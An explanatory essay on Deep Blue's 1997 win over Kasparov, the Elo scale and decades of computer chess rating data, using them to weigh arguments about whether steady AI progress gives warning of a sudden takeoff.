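# Deep Blue's 1997 victory: why steady progress in computer chess was felt as a sudden shock, and what that implies for warning of an AI takeoff

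## The 1997 match and how chess strength is measured

Deep Blue was a chess-playing supercomputer that IBM developed in the 1990s. In May 1997 it defeated Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York, where a win counted one point and a draw half a point. It was the first machine to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time limits. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, an entry in the Chessprogramming wiki, calls the result "a big surprise for most spectators". Yet chess programs had been getting stronger for some forty years, and people had been measuring the gains. Researchers who study the future of AI still discuss the match because it bears on how much notice people get when a machine overtakes them.

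### The machine and its two matches

Kasparov played Deep Blue twice. In the first match, held in Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game. It was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at normal tournament pace. Kasparov won the second game, drew the next two, and won the last two to take the match 4–2. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), who designed the machine's chips, attributed the defeat to gaps in its chess knowledge that Kasparov found and exploited during the match.

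The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were drawn. Kasparov resigned the sixth after 19 moves. He still led 6½ to 5½ over the twelve games of the two matches, though he had faced two different versions of the machine. He asked for a third match, but IBM declined and retired Deep Blue.

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching. A program of this type looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, scores each position it reaches, and works back to the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, outlined the method in 1949, and Hsu describes the chess programs and machines of the 1990s as refinements of it. Looking four plies further ahead (a ply is one move by one side) multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand, even with shortcuts that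 let a program skip hopeless lines, so a program must be much faster to search deeper in the same time.

Deep Blue's speed came from special-purpose hardware. The 1997 machine was an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 processors by Hsu's count (IBM's history of the project gives 32), which controlled 480 chips that could only play chess. Each chip had 1.5 million transistors and ran at 24 MHz, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep blue chip*. That was a quarter of the transistors in a leading desktop processor of the day, but a chip needed only about ten clock cycles to process a position, where a general-purpose computer might have needed 40,000 instructions. Each chip could therefore process 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which gave all 480 together a theoretical maximum of about a billion. In practice the system sustained 200 million positions a second, or nearly 40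 billion for a move that took three minutes.

In a typical search of twelve plies, one processor searched the first four, all 30 processors shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four along with any unfinished exchange of captures. When one side had few sensible replies, the software followed the line to about 40 plies.

Much of this was already in place in 1996, when an earlier version of the machine scored two points out of six, fifteen months before the 1997 victory. Murray Campbell, the AI specialist on the team, described the changes in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed and designed the new chips to recognise more kinds of position, while grandmasters played practice games against it to expose its weaknesses. The team could also adjust, in software, how much weight the machine gave to each feature of a position, and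 did so between games during the 1997 match.

### The Elo scale

How far a machine stood from the champion in a given year is a question about strength, and chess players have had a good numerical scale for strength since the 1960s. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised it for the United States Chess Federation, and the World Chess Federation, known as FIDE, took it up around 1970. An Elo rating means nothing by itself. What carries information is the difference between two ratings, which predicts the expected score: the average number of points per game that a player should take from an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. The usual formula is

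E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

where E is the player's expected score and the two R's are the ratings.

If Kasparov, rated about 2800, plays an ordinary grandmaster rated 2500, the opponent's rating minus his is −300, and dividing by 400 gives −0.75. Ten to the power −0.75 is about 0.178, so E is 1/1.178, or 0.85. In a six-game match, Kasparov should score about 5.1 points and the grandmaster 0.9. The formula does not predict the mix of wins, draws and losses. In a hundred games, 85 wins and 15 losses give the same score as 70 wins and 30 draws.

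In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan starts from the idea that the rating gap between two players determines their expected scores. It follows that equal players each expect 0.5 and that any two players' expected scores add up to 1. The curve relating rating gap to expected score must also be S-shaped, because it has to flatten out as it nears 0 and 1. The rest is convention, including the constant 400, which sets the size of a rating point so that a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of a little under 76 per cent and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent. FIDE (2023) calls the scale "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations.

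A player's rating changes when their results differ from what the rating predicted. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the new rating as the old one plus K times the difference between actual and expected score, where K is a constant that sets the most a rating can change per game. FIDE sets K at 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. If Kasparov drew with the 2500 grandmaster, he would score 0.5 against an expected 0.85 and lose 3.5 points. A player whose rating is too high therefore tends to lose points until the rating is about right.

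The predictions are close but not exact. FIDE uses a printed table that differs slightly from the formula and gives an expected score of 0.92 for a 400-point lead. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* compared predictions with results and found that favourites scored 88.2 per cent in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points. Regan reports a similar small shortfall at 200 points. Errors of that size matter little in judging whether machines improved by hundreds of points over decades, though they would matter in comparing two nearly equal players.

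A beginner has a rating of about 800 and an average club player about 1500. Players use the term "master" for anyone rated 2200 or above. The title of international master requires 2400 and that of grandmaster 2500. Few players are rated far above that. On FIDE's January 1997 list, the tenth-best player had 2690, Viswanathan Anand in second place had 2765, and Kasparov led with 2795. A rival body, the Professional Chess Association, rated him 2827 that year. He had already become the first player to pass 2800. A machine that reached grandmaster level in 1990, for example, would therefore still have had to gain about 300 points to equal Kasparov.

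### Putting machines on the human scale

There are two ways to give a chess program a rating. One is to enter it in games against people who already have ratings and rate it like any other newcomer. Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue that Hsu and Campbell built with fellow graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, was rated this way. In 1988 it won a prize for playing at grandmaster level, with a rating above 2650 on the American scale over 25 consecutive games. Such ratings are comparable only when the games have the same time limit, because people make more simple mistakes when hurried. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes for each side. By Hsu's account, it took another eleven years for a computer to beat one at tournament pace.

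Games against strong humans are scarce and expensive, however, and a program needs hundreds of games before its rating is stable. The alternative is to have programs play each other. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, from its Swedish initials) has kept a rating list based on such games since 1984. According to its question-and-answer text of about 1995, volunteers with no commercial interest in the programs ran 20-game matches at home on their own computers, at an average of three minutes a move. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. They tried to test each program against many different opponents, including old ones, and avoided pairings more than 400 rating points apart because lopsided matches provide very little information.

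Each entry on the list is for a program on a particular machine, because hardware affects the rating. SSDF estimated that doubling the clock speed added about 70 points. In a typical entry, Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium was rated 2440, with a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2391 and 2494. SSDF warned readers to attach no significance to differences of 10 or 20 points.

Games between programs can show that one is 200 points better than another, but no number of them can show whether the two play at club or grandmaster level. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so if SSDF had added 500 points to every program on its list, all the predicted scores would have stayed the same. To set the level, SSDF arranged several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and shifted the whole list to fit the results. The resulting ratings were on the Swedish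 scale, and SSDF reckoned that American ratings ran about 150 points higher for players of the same strength.

The shifts were large. The Chessprogramming wiki records reductions totaling roughly 180 points between 1985 and 1989, about 70 of them in 1989 alone, and a further cut of 100 points in 2000, when the top programs' ratings looked too high compared with those of human players. A correction like this lowers every program at once and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect how much each generation appears to improve on the last. It does change the apparent date of the crossing point, when the best machine becomes as strong as the best human. If programs were gaining 50 points a year, a cut of 100 would make that date two years later.

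In 1995 SSDF was confident of the level of its ratings, which agreed fairly well with results from a yearly tournament in the Netherlands where computers met human players. But it admitted that meaningful games against people were getting harder to arrange as the programs improved. This left the anchor least secure at the top of the scale, the part that matters for a comparison with Kasparov. A single number also may not describe a machine's strength against every sort of opponent. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, an international master of comparable playing strength, although the rating formula would have predicted 2–2 for equally rated opponents. Levy won because he knew the typical weaknesses of computers and steered the games towards them.

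The Swedish list does not include Deep Blue because volunteers had no practical way to test a supercomputer at home. It covers programs that ordinary buyers could run. The evidence for Deep Blue's strength comes from a small number of games, twelve of them against Kasparov.

### Why people who study AI look to chess

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast it would be and whether progress would be smooth or jump suddenly. Both sides look to chess because computer scientists had used it for decades as a yardstick for machine intelligence, and because it offers a rare numerical record of machines approaching the best human and then far surpassing him. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, part of a research project on sudden jumps in technology, uses the Swedish list to look for such jumps in chess and finds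 very regular progress. Chess is a narrow case, with fixed rules and nothing hidden from either player.

IBM calls Deep Blue's victory "an inflection point in computing", while Scientific American, twenty years after the match, described the progress leading to it as "more evolutionary than revolutionary". If progress was steady, why did the result feel sudden? And for a society that wants to be ready when machines match people at something more important than chess, does that feeling or the measured progress matter more?

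## Three readings of the gap between the shock and the record

AI Impacts searched the Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 for any sudden gain equal to ten years of earlier progress and found none. It singled out one smaller jump, worth four years of progress, in 2008. Yet much of the press treated May 1997 as an abrupt turning point. One explanation is that the progress was public but most people weren't following it. Another is that steady progress really does have sudden effects. A third is that the shock came from the match as a public event and had little to do with how strong the machine was. Each explanation implies something different about what would count as warning of an AI takeoff.

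### The approach was in plain view

If people were shocked because they hadn't been watching, there must have been earlier progress to watch. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described that progress in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She wanted to know how long AI that matched an ordinary person would take to match Einstein, and was not trying to explain the reaction to Deep Blue. Chess offered evidence because machines had already crossed the whole human range there. They took about forty years, beating beginners first, then better and better players, and finally Kasparov.

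AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a somewhat longer figure, about 49 years from beginner to superhuman level. It puts the highest recorded human rating at 2882, so the average gain from the beginner's 800 was a little over 40 points a year. At that pace, a program that had just reached master level, 2200, would have needed another 14 years to reach Kasparov's level of 2800.

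People had warning because human players differ so widely in strength. Beginners and champions are some 2,000 rating points apart, so programs overtook one layer of players after another, and club players were losing to computers long before grandmasters were. If the range had been narrow, a machine could have passed everyone between one tournament and the next. The chart that Grace reproduced to show the climb apparently dated from before 1993, so its later values would be projections, which she judged approximately correct. On this view, the people whom the match shocked could have seen the result coming if they had looked at such a chart.

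Grace thought the pattern was common. Poker and Go programs seemed to have improved similarly, and so had backgammon programs, though backgammon took about two decades instead of four. In 2015 Go programs were still below the best humans, and people still argue about how abruptly they closed the gap a year later. Progress in machine translation and automatic driving was harder to measure but also looked gradual. The tasks on which AI had gone from worse than human to better within a few years were usually easy or narrow, such as arithmetic or a simple board game. Grace tentatively concluded that if a general system combines many narrow skills, and each skill crosses the human range slowly and at a different time, its overall ability should not leap either.

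She also gave reasons why general AI might behave differently. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess, whereas general AI may depend more on better algorithms or more training data. And human thinking may benefit far more from extra hardware than chess programs do. She put the gain for chess programs at 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of hardware. For people she made a rough calculation from brain size:

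- The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent of the average, so a doubling amounts to about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
- Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so a doubling would go with a rise of about two standard deviations in intelligence.
- A book on chess talent equates a rise of that size with about 300 Elo points, an estimate that Grace called unjustified.

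If each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 points, a program needs between 33 and 67 doublings to gain 2,000 points from hardware alone, but only seven if each doubling adds 300. Grace considered every step of this calculation shaky, but it shows how an AI built on the principles of human thought could make the same progress in a few years that took chess programs decades.

If her main argument holds, published measures of a trend can supply the warning, provided somebody maintains them and knows where the best humans stand on the same scale. The Swedish volunteers found it harder to place the best humans on that scale as programs improved.

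### Steady progress has sudden effects

Someone who followed the ratings every year might still have found the change abrupt. Andy Jones, an AI researcher, argued in December 2025 that machines improve steadily but reach human level suddenly. Chess was one of his examples, and he gave figures for how quickly grandmasters went from beating computers to losing to them.

The thesis depends on a difference between what improves and what people care about. Suppose a program climbs from 800 points behind the champion to 600 behind. By the Elo formula, its expected score against him rises from 1 to 3 per cent, and nobody outside computer chess has reason to notice. If it later climbs from 100 points behind to 100 ahead, it gains the same 200 points, but its expected score rises from 36 to 64 per cent and it replaces a human as the best player in the world.

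Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks a very fast takeoff is likely, made a more general argument in 2021 in reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that will already have changed the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker system would come first but denied that its effects had to be nearly as large. He argued that 95 per cent of a technology may give far less than 95 per cent of its effect, perhaps less than a tenth.

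Yudkowsky separated a technology from the ability it produces, and that ability from its effect on the world. A small change in one can make a large difference to the next. A nuclear reaction dies away if each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions and grows if it causes 1.001, although the two reactors are almost identical as pieces of engineering. A car that can drive itself in 99 per cent of situations is, in his view, worth almost nothing economically. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. He conceded that a historian can always find forerunners of an invention, but argued that they may not have done enough to warn anyone.

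Christiano replied that such jumps are rare and become rarer as a technology grows more important. New inventions usually work badly at first. Aeroplanes had to improve a lot before they mattered, and by then many people were working on them and progress had become gradual. He treated nuclear weapons as close to the limit of how abrupt a technology could plausibly be.

Both men can find support in chess. The rating record looks like the industrial kind of progress that Christiano expects, yet the title of best player, which the public cared about, seemed to change hands within nine days. Chess is a weak test of their dispute, however, because they were arguing about effects on the economy and on military power, and Deep Blue had almost none. A threshold also need not be close to human level. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, points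 out that an autopilot may be useless until it gains the last fraction of a per cent of reliability, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could transform the world even with a low success rate. A system of the second kind would have large effects well before it was as reliable as a person.

People can also perceive a jump in a gradual change if they see it only as a series of yes-or-no outcomes. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments on this, which the researchers describe in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. They showed more than 700 people a graph for a fictional town, either of its winter temperatures or of whether its lake had frozen each year, with trends of matched strength. Those who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more. In a further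 experiment with about 400 people, those shown yes-or-no data were more likely to see a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it had happened.

"Can a machine beat the champion?" is also a yes-or-no question, so people may have experienced the same illusion in 1997. The comparison is loose, since the volunteers saw many years of data and the chess public saw two matches. But steady progress can give people very little sense of warning, whether its effects are sudden or only seem so. Anyone who waits to feel a change before preparing will have only the short period around the crossing point to prepare.

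### The shock belonged to the event

The remaining explanation starts from doubt that the match marked the point when computers overtook the best human player. AI Impacts treats it as the moment when chess AI became superhuman. Jonathan Schaeffer and Aske Plaat, two computer scientists who reported on the match from New York, disagreed in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997). They congratulated IBM's team on a milestone in computing history, but they did not think the match had shown that a computer was better than the best human. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to take his chances. They also objected that IBM had paid for the right to play him, while a human challenger had to get through qualifying matches against other leading grandmasters, whom Deep Blue had not faced. They suspected that the former champion Anatoly Karpov, whose style was quieter, might have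 given it trouble.

Six games is also a very small sample. If half the games end in draws, as they did in 1997, the Elo formula implies that a machine exactly as strong as the champion will win a six-game match about 39 per cent of the time. A machine 50 points weaker will win about 21 per cent of the time, and one 100 points weaker about 9 per cent. Deep Blue may therefore have won despite being somewhat weaker than Kasparov, though its victory makes a gap of several hundred points very unlikely.

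The public saw a much less ambiguous picture, partly because IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the match's sponsor. Schaeffer and Plaat did not question the officials' integrity, but they noted that IBM was paying all of them. IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million, and had reportedly gained more than $250 million worth from the 1996 match. Newsweek's cover called the contest "The Brain's Last Stand", and other articles compared the blow to human pride with those dealt by Galileo and Darwin. In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) studied newspapers, broadcasts and documentaries of the time and found that IBM and the broadcasters presented the match as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike machine. He concludes that AI companies use games and spectacle to promote their products as new.

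The 1996 match had misled people in the opposite direction. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Kasparov finished it so strongly that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch, but he scored two and a half. They write that Kasparov refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs. The experts had some excuse, because IBM had secretly improved the machine since the 1996 match. But this is a general weakness of milestone events, which are so rare that people keep relying on the last one while the machine changes.

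If the occasion produced the shock, then milestone events are poor signals of ability, whoever wins. Machines may be close to overtaking humans even after a human victory, and may not yet have done so after one narrow machine victory.

### Where the readings agree and where they part

All three readings could be true of the same match. A machine might climb steadily on a scale that few outsiders followed, reach the stretch where results change fastest, and then meet the champion in front of 300 accredited journalists. But each reading implies different practical advice. If inattention was the main cause of the shock, better publicity for trends would fix most of the problem. If effects really are sudden, people must also be willing to act on a trend before anything in their lives has changed. And if the event itself caused most of the shock, people should give single matches and demonstrations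 much less weight.

Which advice is best depends partly on how smooth the record was. Grace's argument requires steady progress near the top of the scale, where the Swedish list's link to human ratings was weakest and where the list omits Deep Blue. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require steady progress, and he had no firm view of the chess trend, though he guessed that it had steepened a little with Deep Blue. The best advice also depends on how ratings translate into results. If the best human players went from winning nearly every game against computers to losing nearly every game within a few years, Jones has a strong case. If the change took decades, there was plenty to notice, and inattention again becomes the better explanation for the shock.

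If inattention caused the shock, it should have affected the public but not the specialists. However, Schaeffer and Plaat write that most of the computer chess community, who had watched more closely than anyone, had not expected the victory yet. The word "yet" means they may still have expected it soon, so it matters whether anyone had forecast the date to within a few years, because a trend that people can read only in hindsight gives no warning.

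The readings also differ on whether a shock makes people act. Yudkowsky has argued that people hold back from responding to danger for fear of looking foolish. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. He says a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and he expects no AI development to make fear of AI acceptable in the same way. Grace (2021) accepted that social pressure makes people less cautious but denied that they need an alarm. She pointed to a rerun of the experiment in which people in company stayed in their seats even with a fire alarm ringing. In her view, societies usually respond through accumulating evidence, growing discussion and a few people who risk embarrassment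 by speaking early. If she is right, a trend can prompt action without a shock like Deep Blue's victory, but if people do need shocks, even a misleading match might be useful. The climate experiments showed that yes-or-no data draws people's attention, but the researchers left the question of whether noticing leads to action to future work.

Finally, AI in general may not resemble chess. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains that Elo ratings work well for games because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess. General ability has no such measure. On an index compiled from many tests by the research group Epoch AI, recent progress looks like a shallow straight line. On a measure from the evaluation group METR, based on how long a task AI can complete, it curves sharply upwards. The essay argues that both show essentially the same progress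 on different scales, and that neither scale has units known to represent equal steps in ability. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get warning from a published trend. It is also a problem for Jones's thesis, because without equal units nobody can say whether progress in general AI is steady.

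## What the rating record shows, and where 1997 falls in it

Two series of ratings cover most of the history of chess machines. One follows the strongest research machines, whose ratings come from games against people in American tournaments. The other is the Swedish list of programs for home computers. Only estimates exist for the 1950s.

### The climb from 1957 to 2023

The earliest figure comes from a chart in *ROBOT* by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Moravec (1998), which shows ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. AI Impacts, which read the first point as 1957, could not find his sources. Moravec attributed most of the rise to a ten-millionfold increase, or about 23 doublings, in the number of move sequences that machines could examine. If each doubling added the 70 points that SSDF measured on home computers, speed accounts for about 1,600 of the 1,900 points,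 and better programming accounts for the rest.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), by the team that built Deep Thought, gives firmer dates for the next steps. A program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the level of the average tournament player (about 1500) in 1966. A Northwestern University program passed expert level (2000) in 1979, and Bell Laboratories' machine Belle passed master level (2200) in 1983. By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought was rated 2552. Its rating for the grandmaster prize in 1988 was higher because the prize counted only its best run of 25 games.

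The Swedish list starts in 1984 with a home chess computer at 1631. On the latest list, which Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, published after 164,540 games, the top program is Lc0 at 3586. Over those 39 years the top rating rose by an average of 50 points a year. Broken into stretches, the two series look like this:

| Years | Ratings | Average gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
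| 1957–1979 | 800 to 2000 | 55 | Moravec's estimate, then US rating |
| 1979–1983 | 2000 to 2200 | 50 | US ratings |
| 1983–1990 | 2200 to 2552 | 50 | US ratings |
| 1984–1997 | 1631 to 2418 | 61 | Swedish list |
| 1997–2007 | 2418 to 2935 | 52 | Swedish list |
| 2007–2008 | 2935 to 3238 | 303 | Swedish list |
| 2008–2013 | 3238 to 3241 | 1 | Swedish list |
| 2013–2020 | 3241 to 3573 | 47 | Swedish list |
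| 2020–2023 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 | Swedish list |

The American and Swedish rating scales have different levels, so yearly gains are easier to compare than ratings. For half a century, the gains stayed between 50 and 61 points a year in every period.

### 1997 was an ordinary year for home programs

During 1997 the top rating on the Swedish list rose 81 points, from 2337 to 2418. The average annual gain over the previous twelve years was 59 points, so this was about 1.4 years' worth of progress. The gain was larger in at least eight other years. New hardware may account for all of the 1997 gain. The leading program at the end of 1996 ran on a 90 MHz Pentium, and its successor ran on a 200 MHz one. By SSDF's rule of 70 points per doubling of speed, that change alone would add about 80 points.

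AI Impacts looked for ten-year discontinuities, jumps that put the top rating ten years ahead of its usual pace, and found none. For 1997 to count as one, the top rating would have had to rise by about 650 points that year, the usual year's gain plus another ten years' worth.

The 2008 jump of 303 points was less than half that size. The average gain until then had been 57 points a year, so this was a little over five years of progress in one year, or about four more than expected, which agrees with AI Impacts' figure of a four-year discontinuity. SSDF moved some of its testing from a 1200 MHz machine to a 2.4 GHz machine with four processor cores and eight times the memory at the same time as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. The average program on the list gained about 120 points at that time, according to an earlier analysis by Grace that AI Impacts cites. On that basis,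 the hardware supplied roughly 120 of the 303 points and Rybka the other 180.

The jump can be only partly an artefact of the Swedish list, although *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online essay that compares programs with the hardware of different years, treats it as one. Grace found that two other rating lists, neither of which had changed its hardware, also recorded large jumps when the new Rybka appeared. On the Swedish list, however, the top rating then barely moved for five years and by 2013 was slightly below its pre-2008 trend, so the largest jump in the record was progress that came a few years early.

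### Where Deep Blue belongs

Deep Blue is not on this curve because SSDF's volunteers could not test a supercomputer at home. Adding it at about Kasparov's level would put it some 430 points above the best home program of 1997, and the chart would seem to jump by seven years of progress. That jump would come from switching from home computers to research machines, which had been ahead for a long time. Deep Thought's American rating of 2552 in 1990 converts to over 2400 on the Swedish scale of the time, a level the best home program reached around the start of 1995. Deep Blue was no surprise compared with its own predecessor. The rise from 2552 in 1990 to about 2850 in 1997 is a gain of 43 points a year, or somewhat more if the American rating was too high.

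The figure of 2850 comes from the match itself. Turned round, the Elo formula gives the rating lead that a result implies:

lead = 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))

where S is the share of the points that a player scored. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, so S is 0.583 and S/(1 − S) is 1.4. The logarithm of 1.4 is 0.146, which makes the lead 58 points. Added to Kasparov's FIDE rating of 2795, that puts Deep Blue at 2853.

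Six games are too few to measure a rating precisely. Deep Blue won two, drew three and lost one. The standard deviation of those results is about 0.34 of a point per game, so the standard error of the average score is 0.34 divided by the square root of six, or 0.14. The 95 per cent range for the score therefore runs from about 0.31 to 0.86, which corresponds to Deep Blue being anywhere from 140 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger. This range is approximate, because the method works best with many games. The two would have had to play more than ninety games to narrow it to 50 rating points either way. Adding the 1996 match gives Deep Blue 5½ points out of 12 and puts Kasparov ahead by 29 rating points, but that combines results from two versions of the machine.

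Regan got more information from the same games by rating individual moves. He used Rybka to evaluate the choices in each position and compared the players' decisions with those in thousands of games by people of known rating. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 ± 190 in 1997 and Kasparov at 2585 ± 260. Deep Blue had played at 2915 ± 200 in 1996, when it lost. These ratings show no leap in the quality of its moves between the defeat and the victory, although with margins this wide the method could easily miss an improvement of 100 points. Regan also warns that the method really measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka's, which may favour a computer.

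Other estimates of Deep Blue's rating are even less precise. *A closer look at chess scalings* puts it "a bit arbitrarily" at 2900. Moravec's chart puts it at only 2700 to 2750, which Regan points out is well below the line through the earlier machines on the chart. The difference between 2700 and 2900 is about four years of progress at the usual rate, so the choice of published estimate can make Deep Blue look late or early.

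### The crossing point has several dates

AI Impacts has given two dates for when chess AI became superhuman. Its study of discontinuities gives the 1997 match. Its later study of the human range says that the victory does not imply a higher rating than Kasparov's, and gives 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list. Kasparov's peak was 2851, and no human has since been rated above 2882. *A closer look at chess scalings* instead gives 2005, with the program Shredder 9, although Shredder ended that year at 2808, still below Kasparov's peak. Programs on the Swedish list passed Kasparov's January 1997 rating of 2795 in 2004.

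The date also depends on SSDF's decision to cut its ratings by 100 points in 2000. Without the cut, the best program would have passed 2851 in 2002, four years earlier. A 100-point cut would usually move the date by two years, but this one moved it by four because the top programs gained only 49 points between the end of 2002 and the end of 2005.

Machines beat Kasparov earlier in games with faster time limits. Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ [2/3]*, a guide for an internet discussion group, mentions that he had already lost speed games to two commercial programs, Fritz and Genius.

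Matches between leading players and later programs offer a check that does not depend on the list. Regan's table of human–computer events includes these results from 2002 to 2006:

| Year | Program | Human opposition | Score, program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Garry Kasparov | 2–2 |
| 2004 | Fritz, Hydra and Deep Junior | Several players, Bilbao | 8½–3½ |
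| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½–½ |
| 2005 | Fritz, Hydra and Junior | Several players, Bilbao | 8–4 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–2 |

In 2002 and 2003, programs played three matches against Kasparov and Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000. Over the eighteen games, the programs and the champions scored nine points each. The best programs on the Swedish list were rated 2759 at the end of 2002 and 2791 at the end of 2003, and these ratings implied close matches against players rated around 2800. The results support the level that SSDF chose in 2000, but only roughly, because a program in a big match might run on a faster machine than a volunteer owned.

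By 2006 machines were ahead. Deep Fritz's 4–2 win over Kramnik implies a lead of 120 rating points, and Hydra's result against Adams, a leading English grandmaster, implies one of more than 400. Both figures are rough because each rests on only six games. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament. People who took the 1997 match as the end of the contest were therefore early, since it came near the start of about nine years in which the best humans and the best available machines were close enough for either to win.

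### Weaknesses in the record

The early part of the curve is the least reliable. AI Impacts found that common estimates for the machines of the 1950s and 1960s range from 800 to 1200. If the right figure for 1957 was 1200, the average gain to 1979 was 36 points a year rather than 55. AI Impacts also reproduces another chart that puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before any computer could play a complete game. Dates are uncertain even in the 1980s. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, credits the program Cray Blitz with the first master rating in 1981, two years before Belle. If that date is right, machines gained 100 points a year from 1979 to 1981 and 39 a year from then to 1990. The long-run average barely changes, but slopes over short periods before SSDF's list began are unreliable.

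SSDF's figures rest on far more games, but they combine the gains from better programs and better computers. The April 1995 list, which Pribut reprinted, lets us separate the two in a few cases. Genius 3.0 was rated 2368 on a 486 computer and 2439 on a Pentium, so the Pentium added 71 points. Genius 1.0 was rated 2285 on the same type of 486, so two rounds of reprogramming had added 83 points.

The rating record was smooth partly because programmers made their discoveries one at a time, and programming might have improved much faster than it did. *A closer look at chess scalings* describes an experiment that repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. Its rating was 3302 with 17.5 million positions a move and about 2800 with 68,000. The essay estimates that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC of 1997, about nine years before any program of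 the day did so. If somebody had found all the improvements in Stockfish 8 in 1997, the Swedish list would have jumped by more than 400 points without any new hardware.

The numbers have also changed since SSDF first published them. In April 1995 the list rated an old machine, the Mephisto Amsterdam, at 1926, but the version people now use rates it at 1827. The 99-point difference almost exactly matches the 100-point cut made in 2000, so whoever compiled the modern version evidently applied the cut to earlier years as well. That was right for anyone looking for jumps, because the curve would otherwise have a false 100-point drop in 2000. But few users have gone back to the original lists. AI Impacts took its figures from an online compilation that it had not verified, and Our World in Data's *About this data* (2026) explains that somebody copied its values up to 2019 by hand from a video.

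A more serious doubt is that points won against programs may be worth less against people, as Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post in a computer chess forum. Programs of the time had the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, and the same blind spots in long-term strategy. A program that calculated slightly further than its rivals could therefore beat them regularly, while a human opponent might hardly notice the difference. Tomic believed SSDF rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. SSDF had observed that the gap between the top and bottom of its list seemed to shrink as more games were played. This may be related, though SSDF put it down to a probable flaw in Elo's system.

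ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* found a similar pattern in games against people. The strongest programs scored worse than their ratings predicted against humans rated more than 100 points below them, though they scored better than predicted against players above 2600. The article estimated the leading programs of its day at 2700 to 2720.

If Tomic was right, the Swedish list exaggerates every year's gain, and progress on the human scale was slower than 50 points a year. A uniform exaggeration cannot hide a jump in 1997 or create one in 2008. The crossing point is much more sensitive to this error, because it depends on the level of the top programs in a few particular years.

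Ratings at the top of the list are no longer tied to human play at all. Pohl (2026), who tests current programs, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 but calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings became impossible once programs were superhuman. The recent flattening of the Swedish list may also be poor evidence about chess skill. Regan suggests that ratings have a ceiling, because a strong program can probably draw some of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If it can draw one game in five, a perfect opponent scores at most 90 per cent against it, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of only about 380 points.

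Small rating differences at the top are mostly noise. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reported Lc0 as the first program to pass 3600, with a rating of 3610 after 297 games. By December, after 600 games, its rating had fallen to 3586.

### Was the measure chosen afterwards?

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still object that ratings were chosen in hindsight. Progress in computer chess can also be measured by positions searched per second, points scored against grandmasters, prizes won or who held the world title. Someone looking back today can pick whichever measure gives the straightest line and declare that the outcome was never in doubt. Elo ratings are convenient for this because they are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. When computers double in speed every couple of years, a chart of ratings therefore tends to show that exponential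 growth as a straight line. A chart of points scored against Kasparov over the same period would be far from straight.

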